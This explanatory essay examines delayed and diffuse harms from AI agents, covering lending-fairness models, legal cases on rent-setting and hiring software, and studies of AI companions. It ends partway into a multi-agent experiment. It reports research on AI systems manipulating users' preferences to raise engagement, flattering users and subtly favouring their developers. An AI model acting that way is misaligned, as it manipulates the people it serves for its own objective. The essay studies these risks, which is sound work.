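# Delayed and Diffuse Harms from AI Agents

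## What the category means and where it comes from

Delayed and diffuse harms from AI systems are those that people tend to notice late or not at all. A delayed harm appears well after the action that caused it. A diffuse harm is hard to see in any one case and becomes clear mainly when someone adds up many cases. The category comes from research on AI agents, which are AI systems that act directly in the world towards long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to reach them. Such an agent might book a holiday, keep a firm's accounts or run its recruitment.

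The name comes from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which lists "delayed and diffuse impacts" among the risks of agents. A year earlier, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) had described much the same thing as "systemic, delayed harms". Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the first author of both papers. The change in wording altered which harms belong to the category.

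### The 2023 paper: agency and slow harm

The 2023 paper addressed researchers who study fairness and accountability in algorithms, a field that had documented a great deal of harm from systems already in use. Chan and colleagues wanted the field to anticipate harm from systems that companies were still building, and they expected economic and military incentives to keep the building going. They declined to draw a line between agents and everything else. Instead they named four characteristics that tend to raise a system's degree of agency, particularly in combination:

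- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how to do so.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

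The paper illustrates agency with a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows the bibliographies and writes up the result. A more agentic system needs only the topic. It finds and compiles the papers, so the user no longer has to choose which ones are relevant, and may not be able to. A factory robot, by contrast, can run for a long time without an operator and still have no agency in this sense, because its actions affect only the product in front of it. The paper also states firmly that none of this moves moral responsibility from people to machines.

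They define a systemic harm as one "pervasively embedded in society" and a delayed harm as one whose cause has a non-immediate impact. Systemic, delayed harms therefore affect groups of people some time after the cause. Neither definition sets a threshold. Taken literally, the second covers an effect that arrives an hour later, so "delayed" is useful only if the gap is understood to be long enough for people to lose sight of the cause.

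Chan and colleagues argued that systems can cause serious harm even if they make only low-stakes decisions, rather than serious ones such as diagnoses or arrests. Each action may look inconsequential, but their combined effect can be destructive, long-lasting and hard to fix. They cited evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. If they are right, a reviewer who examines such a system one decision at a time could approve every decision and still miss the harm.

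They were more cautious about social media, where they found evidence both for and against the claims that it harms mental health, increases political polarisation and spreads fake news. They worried more about the use of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding results, in the software that recommends posts and videos. A recommender trained to raise engagement over a long period has an incentive to change what its users want, since users with different tastes may engage more. Earlier theoretical work had established that incentive. Measuring the effect on a live platform was still an open problem, so this example gives a reason to expect slow harm but no measurement of it.

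### The 2024 paper: delayed and diffuse impacts

The 2024 paper is mainly about visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. It assesses identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways of getting that information. To show why it is needed, Chan and colleagues describe five risks, which they don't present as a complete taxonomy. All five arise because agents may replace human labour instead of assisting it, which would remove the person who would otherwise be watching.

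Malicious use is on the list because a capable agent could carry out an entire dangerous project, such as designing biological or chemical tools, for someone who lacks the expertise. Overreliance is also on the list because people and institutions may hand agents their legal or financial affairs, fail to notice a malfunction, and then find the agent too disruptive to switch off. Agents can also interact badly with one another, much as automated trading programs did in the 2010 "flash crash", when feedback destabilised financial markets. An agent may also start other agents to help it, and since each of these can fail in its own way, stopping the original would no longer be enough.

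The paper gives the remaining category, delayed and diffuse impacts, a single paragraph. It says such impacts are difficult to manage because they may require "sustained attention over long periods of time ...". Impacts may be delayed when users give agents long-horizon goals, and they may be diffuse when agents are widely deployed to automate complex processes. Delay therefore depends on the task, and diffuseness on scale, meaning either many copies of an agent or one agent making many decisions. None of the four characteristics from 2023 concerns scale, so an agent that one firm uses once can score high on all of them and cause no diffuse harm.

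A footnote roughly defines diffuse impacts as those that are "difficult to observe" and show up most clearly when many separate cases are added together.

The paper's main example is a hiring agent that a company tells to keep finding and hiring the candidates who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens résumés, conducts interviews, makes the final decision and then analyses how well its hires perform. Suppose it is biased against some group of applicants. It screens out most of them, so few are interviewed and fewer are hired. Its performance analysis covers only the people it hired, so it includes almost nobody whose success could expose the mistake. A manager working with human recruiters might eventually ask why certain applicants never appear, but here the same agent both selects the hires and evaluates the results.

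Chan and colleagues concluded that bias of this kind could be hard to identify and could become deeply entrenched, and that its worst consequences may be visible only when comparing how companies in aggregate use agents for hiring. The last point is plausible on statistical grounds alone, because a firm that hires thirty people a year will struggle to tell a moderate bias from chance.

In the example, an applicant whom the agent wrongly rejects loses the job that same day. The lopsided workforce comes later, as does anyone's recognition that the rejections formed a pattern. Chan leans towards late recognition in *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog post that summarises the paper of the same title, writing that harmful behaviour may be recognisable as harmful only long after it occurs and giving the diffuse effects of social media as a possible case. It seems best to let "delayed" cover both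 harm that arises late and harm that arises at once but comes to light late. The two call for different responses, because a company can still prevent harm that has not yet arisen but can only repair harm that has gone unrecognised for years.

The 2024 paper briefly gives several more examples. Agents might subtly benefit their developers, as large digital platforms have favoured their own products. Agents that mediate or replace communication between people could have slow psychological and social effects. Widespread deployment could change market structure and displace workers. These are conjectures, and the first two rest on analogy with platforms and social media. The paper reasonably presents them as reasons to start watching for such harms, but the paragraph containing them reports no measured harm from an AI agent.

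### From "systemic" to "diffuse"

The 2024 paper replaced "systemic" with "diffuse" in the category's name. The 2023 paper had already used the phrase "diffuse and long-term harms" in passing, and the 2024 paper kept "systemic" for the risk that many agents built on the same underlying model might fail in the same way.

A harm is more systemic the more deeply it is embedded in society, and more diffuse the harder it is to observe. Racial segregation by law was deeply systemic, but people could see it without statistics. A small billing error that a company corrects within a week can be diffuse, because it is nearly invisible to each customer, but it isn't systemic. The new term, "diffuse," suits a paper about visibility because it defines the harm by the information people lack.

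Not all writers have followed the change. *Governing AI Agents*, a law article by Kolt (2025), cites both papers but still uses the term "systemic harms" for those that stem from changes in behaviour, labour practices and social norms as people delegate economic activity to AI. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) applies the 2023 definition to inequality. If agents are better than people at getting things like concert tickets and mortgages, and richer people have more access to agents, the gap between rich and poor may widen even though every agent serves its own user faithfully. This is a useful addition because the harm involves no malfunction that inspecting a single agent could find.

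Diffuse harms are often confused with harms that many people or organisations contributed to, and similar terms encourage the confusion. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) uses "diffused responsibility" for cases in which several teams and organisations develop and use an AI system and none is fully accountable for the outcome. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call this the many-hands problem in *Regulating AI Agents*. The problem concerns who caused the harm, and a harm with many contributors can still be obvious to everyone who suffers it.

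Four invented cases help to keep the properties apart.

Suppose an agent with access to a company's servers deletes the customer database. This harm is not delayed, because the staff find out within minutes, and it is not diffuse, because the damage is evident from a single case. That holds although many parties may well have contributed to it, including the developer of the model, the firm that connected it to the servers and the employee who approved its permissions.

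Another agent keeps the books of a small firm and enters a debt incorrectly. The accounts look healthy, so the owners spend money they do not have, and a year later the firm cannot pay what it owes and closes. This harm is delayed but not diffuse. An accountant may take several weeks to trace the failure to that entry, but no one has to pool data from other firms to see that this one has failed.

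A third agent handles billing and today overcharges a million customers by one cent each. The harm is complete by the evening, so it isn't delayed. It is diffuse because, although the total is $10,000, hardly any customer will notice a cent, and one who does will take it for rounding. A power cut that darkens a million homes has as many victims but isn't diffuse, because every one of them knows about it. If the company built the billing agent and runs it alone, only one party is responsible for the overcharge.

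The hiring agent has both properties. Its effects build up over years, and a single rejection letter looks the same whether or not bias lay behind it. The applicant knows about the rejection but cannot see that people with similar qualifications and a different background got through. Job displacement, which is on the 2024 paper's list, is similar. A worker knows about the lost job, but the part that agents played in it may show only in industry-wide figures.

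### Is it a useful category?

One objection to this category is that timing and spread are not kinds of injury. Lists of AI harms usually classify them by what happens to the victim. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, sorts harms into financial, physical, reputational and fairness-related ones, among others. Delayed and diffuse harms can fall under any of these headings. The hiring agent belongs under bias, self-preferencing under market power, and the effects of agents on human relationships under psychology. Someone who already has those headings might reasonably ask what is left for another category to cover.

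Every harm in this category also fits into another one, but the category is still justified because it groups harms by what it takes to notice them. Medicine does something similar when it separates chronic from acute illness while also sorting diseases by organ. Biased hiring and a one-cent overcharge are very different injuries, but anyone who examines one case at a time will miss both. The grouping also matches a known gap in reporting. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) rates slow, subtle and diffuse harms as unlikely to enter public databases of AI incidents, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that the companies providing and running AI systems may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects.

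A drawback of the reply is that "difficult to observe" depends on who is looking and with what tools. The overcharge that no customer can see may show up as a single odd total in the company's own ledger, and a harm could leave the category once someone starts keeping better records. This is awkward for a law, which would need a stable definition of what it covers, but it matters much less to someone deciding what to monitor. The category could arguably be split in two, because detecting a delayed harm requires records that last, while detecting a diffuse one requires records that someone can combine.

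A more serious doubt is whether these harms have much to do with agents. Automated decision-making, the use of algorithms to make decisions or carry out policies without human intervention, is far older than the current interest in agents. A model that approves or refuses loans can cause delayed and diffuse harm without planning. Chan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that automated decision-making can often cause similar diffuse and long-term harms, and they described their own work as a continuation of research on it.

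They named two differences. One was that people give an agent a task without low-level instructions for carrying it out. The other was their focus on increasingly agentic systems, such as those that can make decisions in an open-ended environment over long periods without human intervention. They said research on automated decision-making had passed over those systems simply because the systems were not yet in widespread public use.

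That explanation no longer holds. In 2024, Chan described agents as fairly rudimentary, suited to calendar entries and basic web searches. By 2026, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, people were widely using them to produce software, conduct business and automate everyday personal tasks. Researchers on automated decision-making now have good reason to study agents, and the boundary between the two subjects will probably fade.

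The point about instructions is stronger. An auditor can take a fixed formula for scoring job applicants, feed it thousands of invented résumés and see whom it rejects. An agent told to find the best long-term contributors may search differently from month to month, and it also conducts the interviews and judges the results. The auditor then has no single rule to test and can see less of the process. This is a difference of degree, consistent with the paper's treatment of agency as a matter of degree. It is a reason to think agents will make such harm more common and harder to find, though neither paper includes measurements of whether they do, and the rent-setting example involved an algorithm with one narrow job.

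## How harm comes long after the decision

Harm from an AI agent can come late for three reasons. The agent may be working towards a goal so distant that nobody learns for years how its choices turned out. Its decisions may change the people it later makes decisions about, or the data it later relies on. Its effects may also continue after it is switched off.

### Three routes to delay

The simplest case is an agent with a distant goal. Suppose a property company tells an agent to keep maintenance costs as low as possible over ten years, and the agent stops paying for roof inspections. Costs fall at once, and the first leaks appear two years later. A human manager who made the same choice would face the same delay, because it comes from how roofs age. But part of the danger is that an agent can make many such decisions before the first harm appears. If it takes on ten buildings a month, 240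 roofs will have gone without inspection by the time of the first leaks.

Harm can also build up through feedback. *FairSense* (2025) gives the example of a lender that approves the same share of applicants from two groups, one of which starts with lower credit scores. More of that group's borrowers default, which lowers their scores, so the group's next applicants look less creditworthy than the last. The lender can end up treating the groups unequally even though nobody has changed the model. In the lending model in *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a group's application rate also depends on the decisions its members have seen. People who expect a refusal may stop applying, and the lender then collects no data on them, much as the hiring agent gets no data on how its rejected candidates would have performed.

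Effects that remain after an AI system is gone are easiest to see in people's skills. Dubey (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved participants' performance while they had it, but after only about ten minutes of use, they did significantly worse without it and were more likely to give up. The trials establish that there is an after-effect, but not that it lasts for months.

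A hospital case in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) covers a longer period. Staff used AI to plan radiation treatment, which let the hospital treat more patients with slightly better plans. Meanwhile, some staff were losing the ability to plan by hand and check the software's work. One administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" The evidence is thin, mostly staff accounts and an informal exercise with a couple of planners, but the case helps separate harm that happens late from harm that happens early and is noticed late.

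One way to distinguish harms that happen late from harms that people notice late is to ask what a perfectly informed observer would have seen at the time. When the property agent cancelled an inspection, the roof was sound, so the leak is a late harm. In the hospital, monthly tests would have shown the staff's skills declining, so the loss was early and people noticed it late. If the software one day fails and a patient gets a poor plan as a result, that injury is a late harm, though regular testing might have prevented it.

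### A lending rule that passes its audit

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) presents a precise model of delayed harm, in which a bank uses credit scores to decide who gets a loan. The model covers only one round of lending decisions and involves no AI agent, but it shows how a rule that looks fair can later hurt the people it is meant to protect.

A borrower who repays gains points on their credit score, and one who defaults loses points. The effect of a lending policy on a group is the change in the group's mean score:

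change in mean score = sum over all scores of (share of the group at that score × share of those people who get a loan × expected change in score for a borrower)

The policy causes improvement if the group's mean score rises and active harm if it falls. It causes relative harm if the score ends up lower than it would have been had the bank maximised profit, so a group can suffer relative harm even while its mean score rises.

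In an invented example, 20% of a group have a 0.9 chance of repaying a loan, 30% have a 0.7 chance and 50% have a 0.5 chance. Repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150. The expected change is +52.5 points (0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 150) for a borrower in the strongest tier, +7.5 in the middle tier and −37.5 in the weakest.

The bank earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so a loan is profitable only if the chance of repayment is above 0.8. If the bank cares only about profit, it lends only to the top 20% of the group. The table shows what happens when it lends further down the group.

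| Share of the group that gets a loan | Change in mean score | Compared with lending for profit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | This is lending for profit alone |
| 50% | +12.75 | Relative improvement |
| 75% | about +3.4 | Relative harm |
| 100% | −6 | Relative harm and active harm |

Lending to half the group is best for its mean score. Relative harm begins when the bank lends to more than 56% of the group, and active harm begins above 84%.

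Suppose the bank also serves a second group, nine times as large, in which everyone has a 0.9 chance of repaying, and a regulator requires equal lending rates. The bank earns an average of 0.5 on each loan to the large group, so it would give up that profit by cutting lending there. If it raises the common rate instead, it adds nine borrowers from the large group for every extra borrower from the small one. Those nine earn it 4.5, while even the weakest borrower in the small group loses it only 1.5, so the bank lends to everyone. An auditor who visits on the first day finds identical lending rates and no defaults, but the small group's mean score falls by 6 points as the loans come due.

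Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, again assuming a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150. Equal lending rates lowered the mean score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, because a bank that loses more on each default lends less. People were counted as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. The evidence an auditor needs may therefore not exist for nearly two years, and it will be of little use if the bank has deleted its record of the decision by then.

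Equal lending rates can still help. In the invented example, a rule that raised lending from 20% to 50% would have helped. Liu and colleagues found that equal rates could produce improvement, stagnation or decline, and that they are more likely to help when the bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's ability to repay. They also proved that a bank seeking only profit never causes active harm if it lends only where it expects the borrower's score to rise. But such a bank can leave a group well short of the improvement it could have had.

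They acknowledged the model's limits. It treats people who are refused a loan as unaffected, so the harm from a wrongful refusal appears only as a growing gap between groups. They also thought that, over longer periods, the wider economy could plausibly matter more than the bank's choices. A recession could lower everyone's score, and a rise in wages could hide the damage from bad loans. For these reasons, the −6 is not a reliable forecast for ten years ahead.

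### Using past outcomes to prevent harm

The lending model also requires the bank to know how a loan will change each borrower's score, which banks generally don't know. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) removed that requirement in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*. Their method, ELF, needs only records of what happened to people after an earlier model's decisions, such as their savings rate two years later.

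ELF trains a new model on part of the records. It then uses the rest to estimate how people would have fared under that model, giving more weight to outcomes that followed decisions the new model would make more often. If the old model had a 50% chance of approving an applicant and the new one has an 80% chance, the outcome of that approval counts 1.6 times. From these weighted outcomes, ELF calculates a cautious upper bound on the unfairness. The user sets the acceptable risk of an unfair model, say 10%. If the bound is too high, ELF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

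Weber and colleagues tested ELF on data about young people leaving foster care in the United States, with a model that predicted who would find full-time work. Methods that enforced ordinary fairness rules always failed the delayed-impact requirement for Black youth. ELF's models met the requirements for both Black and white youth, but with 1,000 records they were 83% accurate, compared with more than 90% for the other methods. However, the researchers had generated the delayed outcomes with a formula, so the test confirms that the method works as its mathematics predicts but doesn't show how well it would protect real people.

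The guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since someone collected the data. This is a serious restriction because learning about an effect that takes ten years requires records of decisions at least ten years old, so there is less reason to trust the guarantee for slower harms. ELF can also evaluate a decision only if the earlier model had some chance of making it, so when an agent finds a new way to pursue its goal, there are no past outcomes to learn from.

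*Simulating Eutopia* points out that an experiment to measure long-term harm to a protected group would require deploying rules expected to fail, which is unethical and conflicts with fair-lending regulations. Much of this research therefore relies on simulation.

### Systems that gain by changing their users

Lending changes borrowers' credit scores as a side effect, whereas a recommender trained for long-term engagement can increase that engagement by changing its users.

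Suppose someone will watch six minutes of cooking videos a day or five minutes of celebrity gossip, but after a week of gossip acquires a taste for it and watches nine minutes a day. A recommender that maximises today's viewing picks cooking. Over thirty days, however, gossip yields 242 minutes (seven days at five and 23 at nine) and cooking yields 180, so a recommender that maximises viewing over that period picks gossip and changes the viewer's taste without needing to be instructed to.

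A system that predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied the incentive to take the second, unintended route in small artificial environments. With ordinary training, simple systems passed a test of whether they would take it. Many failed once the researchers added a procedure that trained several copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. That procedure compares copies over a longer period, so it favours those that have already shifted their users. In a simulated news service, it made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The researchers had built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so the result shows that training can make drift worse, but not how common the problem is. They proposed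 moving the copies between environments so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simplest tests but not in the news service.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way for companies to estimate how a recommender would change users' preferences before launching it. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how preferences would shift under the new system, and compared that with the shift expected if users saw random content. A company could then penalize the recommender for the difference. With simulated users, a recommender trained on long-term engagement pushed preferences towards a single point. One trained only on immediate engagement did the same less strongly, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it. A year later, when the effect on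 live platforms was still unmeasured, Chan and colleagues listed Meta, YouTube and Spotify among the companies already using recommenders trained by reinforcement learning in their products.

Conversational assistants may have a similar loop. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Participants made that choice immediately after the conversation, so the preference may have been short-lived.

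### What following people over time has found

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that safety work pays too little attention to accumulative risk, which builds up through repeated use, recurring decisions or feedback, without one decisive event. They use the term "trajectory neglect" for the habit of underestimating this risk because catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents are easier to study. In their example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply may be kind, plausible and within the rules, but the conversations as a whole make it harder for the person to consider other explanations.

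Li and colleagues warn that "lower visibility does not establish lower significance", and that difficulty in detecting a harm is not evidence of its absence. They also state that a change in a user is not in itself a harm, since good advice changes people too. Nor is difficulty in detecting a harm evidence that it exists, and anyone who alleges one must name a bad outcome and connect it to the system.

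Some recent trials do make that connection. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks, and the flattering version had the effect described in the title. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks, with a one-day break as the comparison. Only 3.2% of the conversations collected from the 625 participants were about relationships or personal reflection, so the loss of an artificial friend can't easily explain the benefit. The sample included only people willing to stop for $40 a week, who may be less attached to AI than most users.

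Longer studies tend to have weaker designs. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Using the chatbots for companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. But only 439 participants returned, and people whose lives were already getting worse may have turned to the chatbots for comfort. Li and colleagues describe a four-week trial in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. Unhappiness leading to heavy use would produce this pattern, though the result does not rule out harm from the use itself. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 users of its Claude models, also found only an association, with well-being more closely linked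 to how people approached AI than to how much they used it.

All of these studies concern people talking to an AI. The closest evidence on systems that act comes from programming. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) tracked open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The projects produced code significantly faster only in the first two months. Warnings from automated quality checks rose by 30.3% and code complexity by 41.6%. Both increases persisted, so the harm falls on whoever has to change the code later.

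Two later studies found similar effects. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports rising complexity after projects adopted autonomous coding agents, even where they gained little or no speed, though some of these projects differed from the comparison group beforehand. In *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), complexity still rose by 26.7% in projects with structured practices for using AI. These effects are substantial, but complex code burdens programmers and does not by itself injure anyone. Coding agents have improved so quickly that figures from 2025 may not describe current ones.

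No known study has tracked harm to people from deployed agents over the long run. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, propose studying agents with a design from epidemiology, in which researchers follow a group over time and record who falls ill. Each agent would be a member of the group, with its underlying model treated as its genes and its accumulated work as its age. Researchers could then look for recurring behaviors that come before failures. To detect the harms in the lending example, they would also have to follow the borrowers.

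## Diffuse harm and the difficulty of assigning responsibility

Suppose 100 employers use the same software to screen job applicants. It passes 10% of applicants from group A and 8% from group B, although the two groups are equally qualified. Each employer receives 200 applications a year from each group, so at a typical employer 20 people from group A pass and 16 from group B.

A difference of four people gives the employer no reason to suspect anything. The gap is 2 percentage points, and chance alone typically shifts such a gap by about 2.9 points (its standard error). A tool that treated both groups identically would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The applicants know even less, because each of them sees only their own result.

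Across all 100 employers, 2,000 applicants from group A pass and 1,600 from group B, a difference of 400 people. The gap in pass rates is still 2 percentage points, but with 100 times as many applicants the standard error is ten times smaller. The gap is now 7 standard errors, which is far too large to be due to chance.

About eight employers would have to combine their records for the gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. A single employer would need eight years of similar hiring to collect as much data, so without pooled records, a diffuse harm is also detected late. The vendor may have every employer's results, but it cannot compare groups unless it also knows which group each applicant belongs to.

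### Rent-setting software

Chan and colleagues argued in 2023 that many small decisions can add up to serious harm, using rent-setting software as their example. Economists and courts have since examined such software closely. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In its *COMPETITIVE IMPACT STATEMENT* (2026) on the landlord Willow Bridge, the US Justice Department alleges that landlords gave RealPage daily nonpublic data, such as how many tenants had renewed and at what price, and that the software used it to recommend rents to their competitors. A tenant who suspects that the rent is too high would normally compare it with rents nearby, but this won't show that it is too high if the neighbouring buildings use the same software.

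The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, estimated that coordinated pricing cost tenants in buildings that used the pricing software an average of $70 a month, or 4% of their rent. It put the total for 2023 at $3.8 billion. To reach these figures, the council assumed that landlords with the same software were already setting rents jointly, then calculated what they would have charged separately.

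A landlord acting alone hesitates to raise the rent because tenants will move to a rival. If the rivals raise their rents too, fewer tenants leave, and a higher rent becomes profitable. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* models this with the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage of tenants lost when rent rises by 1%. It uses an elasticity of 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all the apartments in a city together. For landlords who use the same software, it uses a value between the two that depends on their combined share of the city's apartments.

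In an invented city, a fifth of apartments use the software and rent for $2,000 a month. The calculation runs as follows:

- The group's elasticity is 4.79 − 0.2 × (4.79 − 1.93), or about 4.22.
- A landlord who maximises profit sets a markup equal to the rent divided by the elasticity. The cost of providing the apartment is therefore 2,000 × (1 − 1/4.22), or about $1,526.
- A landlord with the same cost who acted alone would charge 1,526 × 4.79/3.79, or about $1,930.

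The formula estimates that coordination among landlords would cost each tenant about $70 a month. But it gives a positive cost for any city where competing landlords share the software, even if they have never coordinated, so it cannot establish that coordination took place.

The council took its evidence that coordination occurred, along with both elasticities, from earlier work by the economists Calder-Wang and Kim. Their more recent paper, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026), covers more than 37,000 buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They found that the software had a benefit during the recession, when landlords who used it cut rents and filled more apartments than landlords who didn't.

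In neighbourhoods where more landlords had adopted pricing software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. A quicker response to demand cannot explain this, because it would move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Higher costs in those neighbourhoods could explain it, as could landlords setting rents to maximise their joint profit. To test this, Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how tenants in ten cities choose apartments, then checked whether the rents fitted better with landlords maximising joint profit or their own. The test favoured joint profit among users of the same software, but was inconclusive for users of different software.

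They estimate the extra cost at $53 a month for each of over 4.2 million apartments, or about $2.7 billion a year. They describe the result as "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". The test can identify which of two models fits the rents better, but it cannot uncover an agreement between landlords. The data end in 2019 but the count of apartments is from 2024, so the total assumes that the markup lasted until then.

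The estimates of $70 and $53 are not independent enough to confirm each other, and both are sensitive to the elasticities used. Calder-Wang and Kim now use elasticities of 3.26 and 1.30. If these measure the same things as the old figures, they would raise the council's estimate for the invented city from about $70 to about $120. Both estimates could also be too low, because they leave out landlords without the software, who can charge more when their competitors do.

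RealPage disputes that competitors' rents drive its recommendations. In company statements quoted by Calder-Wang and Kim, it says that a building's own data determine whether the rent should go up or down, and that anonymised data from elsewhere only help decide by how much. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the size of the change affects what tenants pay.

### The RealPage settlements

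The federal government sued RealPage in August 2024, and the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement in November 2025. Its main terms require RealPage to:

- stop its software from using competitors' nonpublic data when it calculates rents;
- train its models only on nonpublic data that are at least 12 months old;
- avoid models that estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state;
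- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices;
- accept a monitor whom the court appoints.

Under the settlement, RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). The two sides agreed to it without a trial or a ruling on any issue of fact or law (Justice Department, *Proposed Final Judgment*, 2025). The company said that the terms "bless the legality" of changes it had already made or planned. Common Dreams also quotes Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, who called the settlement a sham because landlords can fix prices with public data too. The American Antitrust Institute questioned whether it would stop RealPage from managing a cartel by algorithm. The critics have a point, because the settlement mostly restricts data, and landlords who follow a common pricing program might still charge more than they would separately.

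A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc*. Other cases continue. A group of states says the federal deal leaves their own claims intact, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia's case was due for trial in March 2027, but a judge has cancelled that date, Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports.

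Renters did get money from a separate set of class actions. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026. That is less than a tenth of what the council thought tenants had lost in 2023 alone. A court can approve a settlement without finding that the software raised anyone's rent, so the payment does not answer the economists' question.

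### Mobley v. Workday

The closest real case to the hiring agent in the 2024 paper is a lawsuit against Workday, which makes hiring software. Derek Mobley filed it in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

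Mobley's applications went to many employers, so he could notice a pattern that no single employer could see. But he cannot tell from 100 rejections which applicants succeeded, and an applicant might be rejected that many times without any discrimination. To prove bias, he needs data on other applicants, which he does not have.

He also has to explain why Workday should answer for other companies' hiring decisions. He argues that the employers delegated screening to Workday and so made it their legal agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. The court allowed that theory to proceed in 2024. In May 2025 it preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, which allows other applicants aged 40 and over to join. Preliminary certification means that their claims are similar enough for the court to notify them of the case, not that anyone suffered discrimination.

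On 22 June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the claims under California law. The judge found that Workday's headquarters in the state was a sufficient basis for those claims, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Workday denies the allegations, and none of these rulings decides whether its software discriminated.

### Proving harm, cause and responsibility

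Anyone who wants compensation for a diffuse harm has to prove that it happened, prove what caused it and identify who should pay. The RealPage and Workday cases show that a claimant can do one of these without being able to do the others.

Proving harm requires a comparison with something the victim cannot observe. In hiring, pooled records can supply that comparison fairly directly. The comparison is harder for rents, because receipts record only what landlords charged, and economists must use a model to estimate what they would have charged if they had competed.

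The cause of a harm has to be established separately. In the screening example, a gap of 7 standard errors rules out chance, but it can be attributed to the software only if we assume the groups were equally qualified. In a real case, an investigator would have to check that assumption and whether the employers had chosen criteria that produced the gap. In the rent example, the council acknowledged that the cost of coordination should not be attributed to the software if landlords would have coordinated without it.

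Even when the cause of a harm is proven, several parties could be responsible for it. RealPage is both the developer and the deployer of its software, and the landlords are users who supplied the data and set the rents. But the government alleged that RealPage pressed landlords to accept recommendations automatically and required a business reason for each refusal, as the council noted. If that is true, landlords had less power to refuse in practice than on paper. The government didn't have to hold only one party responsible, and it sued both RealPage and six large landlords.

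AI agents are likely to worsen this many-hands problem. If an employer buys a hiring agent from a vendor that built it on another company's model, a bias could come from the model's training, the vendor's design or the goal the employer set. Eight of 35 software developers interviewed in 2026 raised unclear accountability for what agents do, though the sample is too small to show how widespread the concern is.

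The RealPage and Workday cases are good evidence about how diffuse harm and disputes over responsibility arise, but only indirect evidence about AI agents, because the two companies' products have little agency.

### When no agent takes responsibility

Experiments on groups of agents offer more direct evidence, although they measure performance in simulated tasks rather than harm to real people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

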